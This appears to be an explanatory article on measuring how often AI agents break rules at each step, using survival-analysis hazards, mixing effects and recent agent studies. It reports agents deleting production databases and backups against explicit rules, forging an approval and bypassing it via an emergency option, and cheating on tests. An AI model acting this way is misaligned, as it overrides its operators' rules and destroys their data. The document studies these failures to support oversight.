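# Estimating how often AI agents break rules at each step: the measurement problems

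## What a per-step violation probability is

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps to finish a task. Its per-step violation probability is the chance that it breaks a rule at a particular step. Developers and safety researchers want this number so they can decide how much work an agent may do before a person checks on it. They also want to know whether the number rises, falls or stays level as the agent keeps working.

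Coding agents with access to live company data offer clear examples. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing an agent from Replit during a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change live systems. The agent reportedly deleted the live database, wiping out data on more than 1,200 executives (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental-management platform. Chandler's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (2026) reports that the agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless somebody explicitly asked for them. An entry in the OECD's register of AI incidents, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), reports that the agent also deleted the backups and that the whole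 deletion took nine seconds.

Suppose a company gives such an agent one job, to fix a billing bug, and one rule, not to change the production database. A run is one attempt at the job, from start to end. During the run, the agent reads files, edits code and runs tests, and each of these tool calls can count as a step. A violation is an action, or the effect of an action, that breaks a rule in force for the run. In this example, any command that changes the production database is a violation.

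Each study has to define what counts as a step, and the choice can greatly change the estimated probability. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent took 98 actions but changed the outside world only twice. One of those changes was renaming a user account, which the agent was not authorised to do. The violation rate is 1 in 98 if every action counts as a step, but 1 in 2 if only changes to the outside world count.

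### The hazard

The central quantity is the hazard: the probability of a first violation at a given step, given that the run is still going and has had none so far. In symbols:

h(t) = P(first violation at step t | the run is still going at step t, with no violation before t)

The term "hazard" comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, such as a death or a machine failure. As *Survival prediction models* explains, the hazard is a conditional probability between 0 and 1 when time comes in separate steps. In continuous time, it is a rate.

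To estimate h(t), a researcher divides the number of runs whose first violation falls at step t by the number of runs at risk, which are those that reach step t without an earlier violation. If 900 out of 1,000 runs reach step 200 without a violation, and 9 of them change the database at that step, the estimate of h(200) is 9/900, or 1%. The denominator excludes the other 100 runs because they have already finished or broken the rule.

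*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the hazard for rule-breaking agents in almost the same way, but it numbers only the "safety-critical opportunities" in a run and conditions on the run's complete history. The paper's hazard is therefore specific to one history, while h(t) as defined above is an average over all the clean histories that have reached step t. That average can change because the agents' behaviour changes or because the mix of runs still at risk changes.

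### Other numbers that resemble it

In a hypothetical test, an agent completes 100 runs of 50 steps each. At step 10 of each run, it comes across a file containing the production password. In five runs, the agent uses the password to change the database, then changes it again at four later steps. In the other 95 runs, it never touches the database.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
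| Hazard at step 10 | 5 first violations / 100 runs at risk | 5% |
| Hazard at every other step | 0 first violations / runs at risk | 0% |
| Pooled rate | 25 violations / 5,000 steps | 0.5% |
| Chance of any violation in a run | 5 runs / 100 runs | 5% |
| Rate of repeat violations | 20 violations / 200 steps after a first violation | 10% |

All of these are correct, but quoting the pooled rate (total violations divided by total steps across many runs) as "the risk per step" misdescribes every step in the data. The rate averages the one dangerous step with 49 harmless ones, and it counts each of the five offending runs five times.

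Sometimes the records are only detailed enough to calculate a pooled rate. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of 998,481 tool calls by the company's customers, 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. Irreversible actions don't necessarily break rules, but a violation rate from the same records would also have to be pooled, because Anthropic had to look at each call in isolation and could not reconstruct the sequences the calls came from. Without the sequence, it is impossible to tell which calls came early or late, or which followed an earlier violation.

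Medical researchers have long distinguished first events from repeat events, and results for the two can differ. *Interpreting the PISCES trial on fish oil in hemodialysis patients* describes an earlier trial of statins in which the main result, on first events, was neutral, but a later analysis suggested that treated patients had fewer subsequent events. Similarly, an instruction to an agent could reduce repeat violations without changing the probability of a first one.

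### From one step to a whole run

If the hazard is the same value p at every step, the chance of getting through one step cleanly is 1 − p. The chance of getting through n steps cleanly is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one violation is whatever remains:

P(any violation in n steps) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1% and n = 500, the chance of at least one violation in a run is about 39%. Multiplying 500 by 0.1% gives 0.5, which is the average number of violations per run if the agent carries on at the same rate after each one. Some runs would have two or three violations, so fewer than half would have any.

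The formula can also be used, with care, to estimate a per-step probability from a per-run rate. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on office tasks that an agent could complete only by breaking a rule. When the rule was in an internal document, agents broke it in 32.2% of runs. That rose to 43.6% when the researchers told the agents to see the task through and sent them back to work up to six times if they stopped. But the median number of tool calls per run also rose, from 22 to 41. If, in each condition, every run had the median length and every call had the same violation probability, that probability would be about 1.8% without the pressure and 1.4% with it, a decrease even though the share of runs with a violation rose.

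That calculation is far too crude to show that pressure makes an agent safer at each step. The 12 models had very different violation rates, and the call counts include calls made after a violation. In matched pairs where only the pressured run broke the rule, Lee and colleagues found that half the violations came before the agent was first sent back. So the extra rounds of work did not cause all the extra violations. The calculation does show that a per-run rate cannot substitute for a hazard when run lengths differ.

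When the hazard changes from step to step, each step contributes its own factor. *Reduction techniques for survival analysis* gives the general form, in which the chance of no event is a product:

P(any violation in n steps) = 1 − (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(n))

If the hazard is 0.1% for the first 250 steps and 0.2% for the next 250, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.999²⁵⁰ × 0.998²⁵⁰, or about 53%.

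None of this requires the steps to be independent, because each factor is already conditional on a clean run up to that point. Shen and colleagues use this to show that if the hazard never falls below some positive value ε, whatever the clean history so far, the chance of a violation within n opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches certainty as n grows. The chance need not approach certainty if the hazard stays above zero but has no such lower bound. For example, if the hazard starts at 1% and halves at every step, the total chance of a violation stays below 2% however long the run lasts.

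### Why the shape matters

Three agents can have the same chance of a violation over 500 steps and still need different supervision. In the table, one agent's hazard doubles halfway through the job, another's stays constant, and the third's halves at the same point. The last column applies if the operator can split the job into two runs of 250 steps and a fresh start returns the hazard to its opening value.

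| Hazard | Any violation by step 250 | Any violation by step 500 | Longest run with a chance of 25% or less | Any violation in two fresh runs of 250 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, then 0.2% | 22% | 53% | 268 steps | 39% |
| 0.15% throughout | 31% | 53% | 191 steps | 53% |
| 0.2%, then 0.1% | 39% | 53% | 143 steps | 63% |

An operator who will accept a 25% chance of a violation can let the first agent run almost twice as long as the third. Restarting halfway lowers the first agent's risk, leaves the second's unchanged and raises the third's, because the third agent has to repeat its riskiest steps. A benchmark that reported only the 53% would not show these differences.

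The simplest assumption is a level hazard, meaning the same probability at every step. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argues that this roughly fits how agents fail at tasks, though failing a task is different from breaking a rule. Other behaviour departs from it sharply. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, ran 84,540 trials in which an agent could wait 20 steps for a larger reward or claim a smaller one at any step and end the run. Claiming early broke no rule, but its per-step probability is calculated the same way. Agents claimed early in 17.6% of trials, which a level hazard of just under 1% per step would produce. In fact, 6.2% claimed at the first step, and the hazard averaged about 0.7% over the remaining 19. The pattern also differed between models. Some had a nearly flat hazard, some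 had a spike at the start, and two had a second period of risk late in the run.

The per-step violation probability matters more in practice as agents work unattended for longer. Anthropic reports that the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted stretches of work by its coding agent grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The median stretch was about 45 seconds. Most of the evidence from everyday use therefore covers the early steps of a run, although the decision to allow longer runs depends on how often agents break rules at later steps.

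### What "escalation" can mean

People use the word for three different things. One is a hazard that rises with step number. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) describes one way this could happen. Its agents rarely defied a rule at once; the intention to break it appeared only after repeated obstacles suggested that no permitted route would work. When the instructions conveyed no urgency, the same deadlock ended in a refusal. Shen and colleagues describe another way, in which a rule from early in a long history has less influence on the agent's later actions. In 11.5% of their matched pairs, GPT-5.5 kept a rule when the current request stated it but broke the same rule when it appeared only in the earlier history. They suggest that a longer history may cause the hazard to rise, but don't claim that it always does.

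The word can also mean that risk rises after a violation. An agent that has changed the production database once may change it again, perhaps to repair the damage. Epidemiologists call this event dependence, and *Left-censored recurrent event analysis in epidemiological studies* lists falls, sickness absence and hospital admissions for heart failure as examples where earlier episodes are associated with a higher hazard of the next. Because h(t) covers only the first violation, measuring event dependence requires a second hazard, for the next violation given that one has occurred.

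There is a little evidence on how a first violation affects what a language model does next. In a two-turn experiment in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), a neutral follow-up question led the model Kimi to correct 62% of its violations, but only 20% of those induced by cost pressure. This compares two kinds of violation, so it does not show that a violation makes another more likely than a clean first turn would.

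Finally, escalation can mean that violations grow more serious. In one of Lee and colleagues' runs, an agent first tried to sign an approval under a colleague's name. When the tool rejected the attempt, the agent released 14 orders through an emergency option. Violations can become more serious without becoming more likely. From here on, escalation means a real rise in an agent's hazard, either as a run goes on or after an earlier violation. Severity matters here only where the stakes of a step affect how well anyone can measure its risk.

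### Escalation and apparent escalation

Apparent escalation is a rise in the estimated violation rate, whether or not any agent's hazard has risen. Suppose half the runs in a data set come from a careful agent with a constant 0.1% chance of a violation per step, and half from a careless agent with a constant 1.9% chance. Across all runs, the rate at the first step is 1%. Among the runs with a violation at that step, about 95% belong to the careless agent, so their rate at the next step is about 1.8%. Risk seems to nearly double after a violation, but only because the runs with a violation are mostly the careless agent's.

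Criminologists face the same problem. Past offending can predict future offending because the offence changes the person, which they call state dependence, or because some people were always more likely to offend, which they call population heterogeneity. Ozer, Demir and Akbas (2026) apply both terms to AI in *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence*. They gave 44 model versions the same programming tasks, each with one test that an agent could pass only by cheating. The model version explained 44% of the variation in cheating, against 5% for the task and the pressure on the agent. This suggests that population heterogeneity should be taken seriously, since a data set that mixes models is likely to contain something like the careful and the careless agent. The study compared versions, so it does not show whether any agent's hazard changes within a run.

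Several other problems can create apparent escalation or hide a real rise. Researchers may define steps and violations differently. Judges, the models or people who read the records, miss some violations and report others that never happened. Runs end early, so their later steps are never observed (censoring). There may be too few violations to estimate the probability at a single step. Late steps often differ in kind from early ones and offer more or fewer chances to break a rule. Runs that share a model or a task also tend to be similar, so a thousand of them may hold much less information than a thousand independent runs.

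## Evidence for steady, falling and rising risk

Researchers disagree about whether an agent's risk stays level, falls or rises as it works, and each view has data to support it. Most of the data measure task failure, which is a poor proxy for rule-breaking. For example, an agent might be told to fix a billing bug without changing the production database. It could fail to fix the bug without breaking any rule, or it could fix the bug by changing the database, which a test that checks only for the bug would record as a success.

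### Steady: a half-life for agents

The evidence for steady risk comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. METR ran agents on 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, and measured each task's length by the time people needed to complete it. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes.

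Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute the task would take a human. Its chance of success then declines exponentially with task length, and its 50% horizon is its half-life. A half-life of 59 minutes means a failure chance of about 1.2% per minute. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one task has a 25% chance of completing a task twice as long.

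The model has one free parameter, so any one horizon determines all the others. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, which Ord considers close enough given the noise in the data. The 99% horizon should be about one-seventieth of the 50% horizon, or roughly 50 seconds for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

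Ord reasons that a long task is a chain of subtasks, all of which the agent must complete. If every subtask has the same independent chance of going wrong, the exponential curve follows. The subtasks don't have to be equal in length. The model predicts the same chance of success whether an hour's work is six 10-minute pieces or one of 20 minutes and forty of one minute. The model also suggests that agents seldom recover from mistakes, because one failed subtask makes the whole task fail.

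Ord favoured a constant failure rate partly because it was simpler. He said the exponential curve it implies fitted about as well as METR's two-parameter curve, though he had not compared them formally and said that somebody should. He also noticed that people's failure rate did not seem constant. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant rate would predict about 6% success at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. People may be better at correcting their mistakes. Alternatively, the human curve may average over people of different ability, which would make the failure rate seem to fall even if each person's was constant. Ord noted in a footnote that mixing easy and hard tasks could have the same effect on the curves for agents.

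The chain argument would apply to rule-breaking if the agent had an independent and roughly equal chance of breaking a rule at each step. METR's results can't show whether this is true, because they record only whether the agent succeeded at the task.

### Falling: the Weibull fits

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, a standard tool of survival analysis that lets the failure rate change with time:

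S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

Here S(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, and s sets the time scale. The hazard is proportional to tᵏ⁻¹, where k is the shape parameter, so it falls with time if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is Ord's. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Hamilton's estimates of k were between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans.

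The table shows what these shapes would mean for three workers who all have a 50% horizon of one hour.

| Shape k | Success on a 10-minute task | Success on a 4-hour task | Change in hazard each time t doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 6% | None |
| 0.6 | 79% | 20% | Falls by 24% |
| 0.37 | 70% | 31% | Falls by 35% |

An agent with a lower shape parameter therefore does worse on short tasks and better on long ones. The hazard can fall if agents that misunderstand a task fail early, because an agent still on course after an hour has then probably understood it.

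In February 2026, Ord gave up his earlier view, writing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate / half-life". He changed his mind because the estimated shape parameter was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone did not persuade him, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

He remained unsure about much of this. Claude Opus 4.5 had a long 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% horizon, and he had expected a Weibull shape parameter close to the human one to explain the gap. The estimate was instead similar to those for other agents, which left him "pretty puzzled". METR's curve also fits slightly better than the Weibull, and their estimates of the 99% horizon differ by a factor of 20. That difference matters for rule-breaking because operators usually care about events much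 rarer than one run in a hundred.

These fits also concern task failure, and "later" means a longer task, not a later moment in the same run. METR's data give only one outcome per run, so Hamilton could not observe whether the hazard fell within a run. Zhao proves that no curve of this kind, however well measured, can rule out a hazard that rises within each task.

Bogdanov and colleagues recorded when events occurred within runs, and the spike at the first step of their waiting experiment looks like a falling hazard. However, the event was giving up a larger reward, which is neither a task failure nor a violation. The agents attributed 43% of the claims in the first six steps to impulse or craving, but only 16% in the last six, when fatigue had risen to 20%. Early and late events may therefore have different causes, in which case a single falling curve combines two processes.

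### Rising: mistakes that build up

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) analyzes 10,664 runs of nine models on four kinds of synthetic task, such as keeping account balances up to date or following a hidden chain of links with a tool. In the longer runs, the share of correct steps fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third, which Mittal interprets as a rising hazard.

The fall in accuracy that Mittal reports doesn't show that the hazard rises during a run. Mittal also reports that an agent rarely recovers after an error, so many of the wrong steps late in a run result from one early mistake. Suppose every run has a constant 2% chance of a first error at each step, and every step from the error onwards is wrong. Over 30 steps, average accuracy would be about 90% in the first ten and 60% in the last ten, which is a steeper fall than Mittal's even though the hazard stays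 constant.

There are other reasons to be careful with this study. The three proprietary models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, are small and old by late 2026. The study's main finding, that a constant per-step reliability best describes 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, supports the steady reading. Mittal also projects 42% success at eight steps from an average per-step reliability of 0.61, although 0.61 to the eighth power is about 2%. The higher figure might come from averaging the curves of strong and weak models, but Mittal doesn't explain it.

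The hidden-chain task gives better support for a rise. Qwen2.5-72B always succeeded on chains of two and four links, and succeeded 87% of the time on chains of eight. At a constant hazard, its success rate on chains of sixteen would have been about 76%, but it was 13%. However, the success rates on this task are all multiples of one-fifteenth, so each is probably based on only about 15 runs, and two smaller models did better on sixteen links than on eight.

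Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, avoided the problem of inherited errors. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers. At each turn the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. Accuracy per turn still fell as the task went on.

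To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of errors. The model did worse at turn 100 when the history contained more errors. With an error-free history, the largest models were still almost perfect at that turn. For those models, errors rose mostly because of earlier errors, and the length of the run contributed little. This pattern corresponds to escalation after a violation. Earlier errors did not have this effect on Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

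Reasoning does not prevent every rise in risk. Zhao gave two open reasoning models long chains of simple calculations. In runs of a fixed length, the hazard of a first error built up faster in the second half than in the first for at least some of the problems. All of this evidence concerns wrong answers, and a model that makes more calculation errors as a run goes on does not necessarily break rules more often.

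### Rising: rules from far back

Some studies do count broken instructions. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) reports that the odds of compliance were about 5.6% lower for each additional function a coding agent wrote. If an agent started at 90% compliance and the odds fell at exactly that rate, compliance would be about 83% after ten more functions. The decline was uneven, so the 5.6% is an average rather than a constant change per function.

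The risk also seems to depend on the kind of rule. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) tested models in a software-debugging session under eight formatting rules, three requiring something in every reply and five forbidding something. At turn 13, Mistral Large 3 always included the required incident number but broke the ban on bullet points in 63% of its replies. Gemma 4 31B broke almost no rules in 363 trials. Bullet points are harmless, and a model that has used them once may continue in the same format. A rising share of replies that break a rule therefore does not establish that the risk of a first violation is rising.

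Shen and colleagues ran the most carefully controlled comparison, using rules whose violation could do real damage. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to delete a data file but to back it up first. The conversation then moves to other topics before the user asks the agent to resume the deletion. The researchers varied only two things: whether the conversation in between was short or long (about 6,000 tokens), and whether the final request repeated the rule. They built all four versions of 103 scenarios and ran each version five times per model, for 515 runs per model in each condition.

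The table shows how often GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the rule.

| | Final request repeats the rule | Rule appears only in the earlier history |
|---|---|---|
| Short history | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Long history | 1.0% | 12.4% |

Neither a long history nor the user not repeating the rule raised the rate of rule-breaking on its own, but together they raised it twelvefold. With both present, the other four models the researchers reached through an API broke the rule in 9% to 10% of runs, and the small Qwen3.5-4B did so in 31%. The agent finished the job in all of these runs, so a benchmark like METR's would have counted them as successes.

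This is good evidence that an agent can stop applying a rule that is still in its history, but weaker evidence about a long run of work. The intervening history was idle conversation, not the agent's own actions, and the agent had at most five rounds to finish the task. The study therefore measures risk over a short burst of work after conversations of two different lengths, and it cannot show how the hazard changes between step 50 and step 500.

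Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied long runs in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. When an agent's history nears the limit of what the model can take in, the agent writes a summary and continues from that. This is called compaction. In one benchmark, agents had to rebuild a piece of software without copying the original, wrapping it or using the internet. On average, the first summary left out about one of these three rules, and the tenth left out about two. An agent might well be more likely to break a rule that is missing from its summary.

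In these runs the cheating began before the first compaction, so Salle and colleagues conclude that rules lost in compaction cannot explain when an agent starts to cheat. Cheating may even cause the loss, because an agent that is already breaking a rule has little incentive to restate it in its summary. At the lowest token limit, the GPT models compacted their history 15 to 28 times per run on average, so a violation before the first compaction would have come early in the run.

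### Where the readings part

Some of the disagreement is about what "later" means. It can mean a longer task, a later turn, another function or more conversation before a single decision. The choice of unit can also reverse a result. An agent with a constant 0.1% hazard per tool call has a hazard of about 0.5% per human minute if the early minutes of a task take five calls each. If the later minutes take ten calls each, its hazard per minute doubles to about 1%, even though its hazard per call stays the same.

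The studies also detect events differently. Shen and colleagues used programs to check each action and the final state of the system, so a long record was no harder to check than a short one. Salle and colleagues had a language model read the runs. If such a judge misses more violations towards the end of a long record, it will hide a real rise in risk.

The apparent trend in the hazard also depends on which runs are still under observation. Mittal kept scoring runs after their first error, which made the hazard seem to rise. Bogdanov and colleagues' runs ended at the first claim, so agents that tend to claim early dropped out and the late steps came mostly from agents that tend to wait. That can make the hazard seem to fall.

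The counts behind the percentages are often small. GPT-5.5's 1.0% with a long history and a repeated rule represents about five runs, compared with about 64 for the 12.4%. That gap is far too large to be chance, but five events are too few to tell whether the 1.0% rate was rising or falling. Salle and colleagues made only two runs for each task and configuration.

The mix of steps also differs. Every turn in Sinha and colleagues' experiment was the same small addition task, whereas a coding agent moves from reading files to changing them, so its risk could rise because its later steps are more dangerous.

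The runs in a study are seldom independent. Shen and colleagues' 515 matched pairs for GPT-5.5 came from 103 scenarios, so they resampled whole scenarios to calculate their 95% interval. The agent kept the repeated rule but broke the unrepeated one in 11.5% of pairs, with an interval of 6.4% to 17.1%. Treating the pairs as independent would have given an interval about half as wide, roughly 8.7% to 14.3%.

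## The case that existing data cannot decide

Sceptics argue that the data collected so far cannot show whether an agent's risk stays level, falls or rises during a run. One reason is that when a data set mixes runs that differ in risk, the average can fall or jump even if no run's own risk changes. The other is that most published evaluations omit details needed to estimate a hazard.

### Mixing

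In a hypothetical set of 10,000 runs, half have a constant hazard of 0.1% per step ("careful" runs) and half have a constant hazard of 2% ("careless" runs). The records don't show which runs are which. Careless runs break the rule sooner, which removes them from the runs at risk, so careful runs make up a growing share of those that remain.

| Clean steps so far | Careful runs at risk | Careless runs at risk | Estimated hazard at the next step |
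|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1.05% |
| 50 | 4,756 | 1,821 | 0.63% |
| 100 | 4,524 | 663 | 0.34% |
| 200 | 4,093 | 88 | 0.14% |

After 100 steps the estimate has fallen by two-thirds, yet no run has become any safer.

If runs continue after a violation, the same mix also produces the apparent jump in risk described earlier. Of the runs that break the rule at step 1, about 1.9% break it again at step 2, compared with 1.04% of the runs that were clean at step 1. The apparent jump is larger when the first violation comes later. A first violation at step 101 seems to raise the risk from 0.34% to about 1.5%. The share of all 10,000 runs that break the rule at any given step, whether for the first time or not, stays at 1.05%. A researcher could therefore find falling, rising or level risk in these runs, depending on which runs they count at each step.

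Demographers have known about this problem for decades. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, discuss people released from prison, who become less likely to reoffend the longer they have been out. Each person's risk may be falling, but the same decline would appear if some had reformed and others had not, and the risk in each group stayed constant. Divorce rates rise in the first years of marriage and then fall. This could mean that marriages are most likely to fail after a few years, but Vaupel and Yashin show that the same pattern could arise if some couples would never divorce and all the other marriages weakened steadily. The same two explanations could account for a cluster of violations in the middle of agents' runs.

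Mixing careful and careless runs can also hide a real rise in hazard. Suppose the hazard of every run in the example doubles steadily over 100 steps, from 0.1% to 0.2% for careful runs and from 2% to 4% for careless ones. The estimated hazard still falls, from 1.05% to about 0.40%, because careless runs break a rule and drop out of the estimate fast enough to outweigh the rise in each run's hazard.

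The effect of restarting an agent depends on why its runs differ. Suppose a run has been clean for 100 steps and the operator restarts the agent on the same task. If the task determines whether a run is careful or careless, the new run is probably careful too, and its risk stays near 0.34%. If each run becomes careful or careless by chance at the start, perhaps by reading the rule correctly or misreading it, the restart returns the risk to 1.05%. The estimate falls in the same way in both cases, so the operator cannot use it to tell them apart.

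Economists, like criminologists, have to explain why an event seems to become more likely once it has happened. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, asked why women who had worked in the past were more likely to be working now. He pictured people drawing red and black balls from urns, where a red ball means that the event happens. Under population heterogeneity, people have different urns whose contents never change. Under state dependence, everyone starts with identical urns, and each red draw adds more red balls to that person's urn.

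Heckman adds a version in which the contents of each urn change at random, regardless of what its owner draws. Recent draws then predict the next one better than old draws do. Similarly, an agent might spend 30 steps working with confusing files and then move on. Its violations could cluster in those steps without any of them causing the next.

Researchers need each individual's history to tell these versions apart, because totals across people fit all of them. Heckman had such histories for married women. Among those past their childbearing years, having worked before still made a woman more likely to be working, even after he allowed for differences between the women. Methods that handled those differences poorly greatly overstated the effect. Both explanations can be true at once, so finding large differences between agents would not rule out real escalation after a violation.

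### What success curves leave open

Zhao applies the mixing argument to METR's data on task success. Ord gave up the constant-hazard model because of Weibull fits with a typical shape parameter of about 0.6, but those fits pool tasks of different difficulty. Zhao proves that the shape fitted across tasks is only a lower limit on the shape within each task. A fitted shape of 0.6 is therefore compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard within every task (shapes of 0.6, 1 and 2, for example). In one of Zhao's simulations, every task had a constant hazard but some tasks were harder than others, and the fitted shape was 0.53, a steeper apparent decline than in the fits Ord relied on.

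A similar result holds for the curve that METR uses. Constant hazards that differ between tasks can reproduce the whole curve whenever the 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are almost exactly at that limit, with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The curve therefore gives no reason to prefer a falling hazard, though it does not show that the hazards are constant.

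Repeated runs of the same task provide some of the missing information. Suppose an agent succeeds in half its runs on hour-long tasks. Two runs of the same task will both succeed 25% of the time if every task gives it an even chance, but 50% of the time if it always succeeds on half the tasks and never on the rest. So how often repeated runs agree indicates how much the tasks differ. According to Zhao, other researchers found that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were unanimous, against about 60% predicted under independence.

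From this Zhao derives an estimate of the shape within tasks. Let S(t) be the chance that a single run succeeds on a task of length t, and let k be the shape within each task. Then:

P(two runs of the same task both succeed) = S(2^(1/k) × t)

Two runs of a task carry twice the total hazard of one. If the hazard is constant (k = 1), a single run of a task twice as long carries the same total. If the hazard rises within a task, a smaller increase in length doubles the total. With one of Zhao's example curves, a single run at the 50% horizon succeeds half the time in all three cases below, but two runs both succeed 33% of the time if k is 0.8, 36% if k is 1 and 43% if k is 2.

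Zhao applied the method to METR's two public releases of data on individual runs. None of the 95% intervals in the main analyses pointed clearly to a falling hazard. In the older release, the intervals for all five leading models pointed to a rising one. In the newer release, nine of ten leading models showed a rise when all tasks were included, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks whose lengths came from timing people. The apparent rise may therefore depend partly on how METR estimated the lengths of the other tasks. Interpreting it as a real rise also requires runs of the same task to be independent. If runs launched together share a fault, their outcomes will agree more often, which looks like a rising hazard.

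### The same steps in a longer task

Even a clear result from repeated runs describes the hazard within a run only if the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption, where a prefix is the part of a run up to a chosen step.

Suppose an agent completes 80% of 24-step tasks and 50% of 48-step tasks. Perhaps 80% of runs on the longer task also get through the first 24 steps, but only 62.5% of those get through the rest. The hazard then rises from about 0.9% per step in the first half to 1.9% in the second. Alternatively, the longer task may be harder from the start, with a hazard of about 1.4% at every step, so that 71% of runs get through the first half and 71% of those get through the second. Both accounts give the same final success rates, although the hazard rises within the run only in the first. Zhao proves that whenever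 success falls with length, some account that satisfies the prefix assumption will fit the final outcomes exactly, so more tasks or a better curve would not show which account is right.

To test the assumption, Zhao created arithmetic problems in which every 24-step problem was the first half of a 48-step problem. The model received a starting digit and two lists of numbers. At each step, it multiplied the previous result by the next number in one list and added the next number in the other. A wrong digit breaks no rule, and the model used no tools, so the experiments test the reasoning behind the hazard estimates but do not directly measure violations.

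In the pilot, the open model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the problem had 24 steps and in 573 of 800 when it had 48, so the error rate on the same 24 steps rose from 13% to 28%. Accuracy on those steps was lower in the longer version for 65 problems, higher for 17 and the same for 18. On two further sets of problems, accuracy fell by between 9.5 and 14 percentage points.

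The second model, gpt-oss-20b, made so few errors on short problems that Zhao compared 48-step problems with 96-step ones. Its accuracy on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower in the longer version, with a 95% interval of 26.0 to 36.7. In 69 of the 800 longer runs, it gave no readable answer, which counted as a failure. Even if all 69 were treated as correct on the first 48 steps, accuracy would still have fallen by at least 22.8 points.

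Much of the effect came from the input. A problem with twice as many steps also has lists twice as long, so Zhao added versions that kept the long lists but required only the first half of the results, and included a sentence to tell the model where to stop. Comparing these versions split the total effect into three parts.

| Source of the fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
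|---|---|---|
| Longer lists | 11.5 | 16.9 |
| More steps requested, without the added sentence | 1.3 | 11.4 |
| The added sentence | −3.3 | 3.3 |
| Total | 9.5 | 31.5 |

For Qwen3-8B, the longer lists accounted for the whole fall, and the effect of requesting more steps was too small to distinguish from zero. For gpt-oss-20b, the lists accounted for about half of the fall. The longer lists added only 144 tokens to Qwen3-8B's input, very little by the standards of research on long inputs. They also led the model to write about 42% more, so the experiment cannot show whether the longer input or the longer reasoning caused the errors.

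Where the errors occur also matters. In one experiment with Qwen3-8B, among runs that were correct up to step 18, 1.8% went wrong in steps 19 to 24 when the problem ended at step 24, compared with 13.4% in the same steps when it continued to step 48. The hazard at these steps therefore depended on the length of the problem as well as on the step number. When Zhao gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a new problem, starting from the correct value, the error rate fell to about that of a short problem.

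Something similar could easily happen with rule-breaking. An agent given a long job may receive more instructions and files at the start than one given a short job. If the extra material makes the agent more likely, from the first step, to overlook a rule, long jobs will show a higher risk per step than short ones, even if the risk never rises during a run. This kind of effect exaggerated the rise in Zhao's data. In one comparison, the estimated shape was about 7.5 based on final outcomes and 4.2 based on steps within the runs. Zhao treats the direction of that difference as informative but not its size.

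These experiments are careful, but they cover two fairly small open models and one kind of problem. Zhao fixed the main tests and the code before seeing each set of results, but did not deposit the plans in an outside registry. It is still unknown whether the prefix assumption fails for agents doing real work, and by how much.

### The state of the records

The other part of the sceptical case would hold even if every run had the same risk. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) audited 102 agent-safety evaluations and 22 incidents to see whether hazards could be estimated from the published information. In Bouke's model, completing the task, stopping safely and breaking out of the permitted scope are competing ways for a run to end, so a full estimate needs records of all three.

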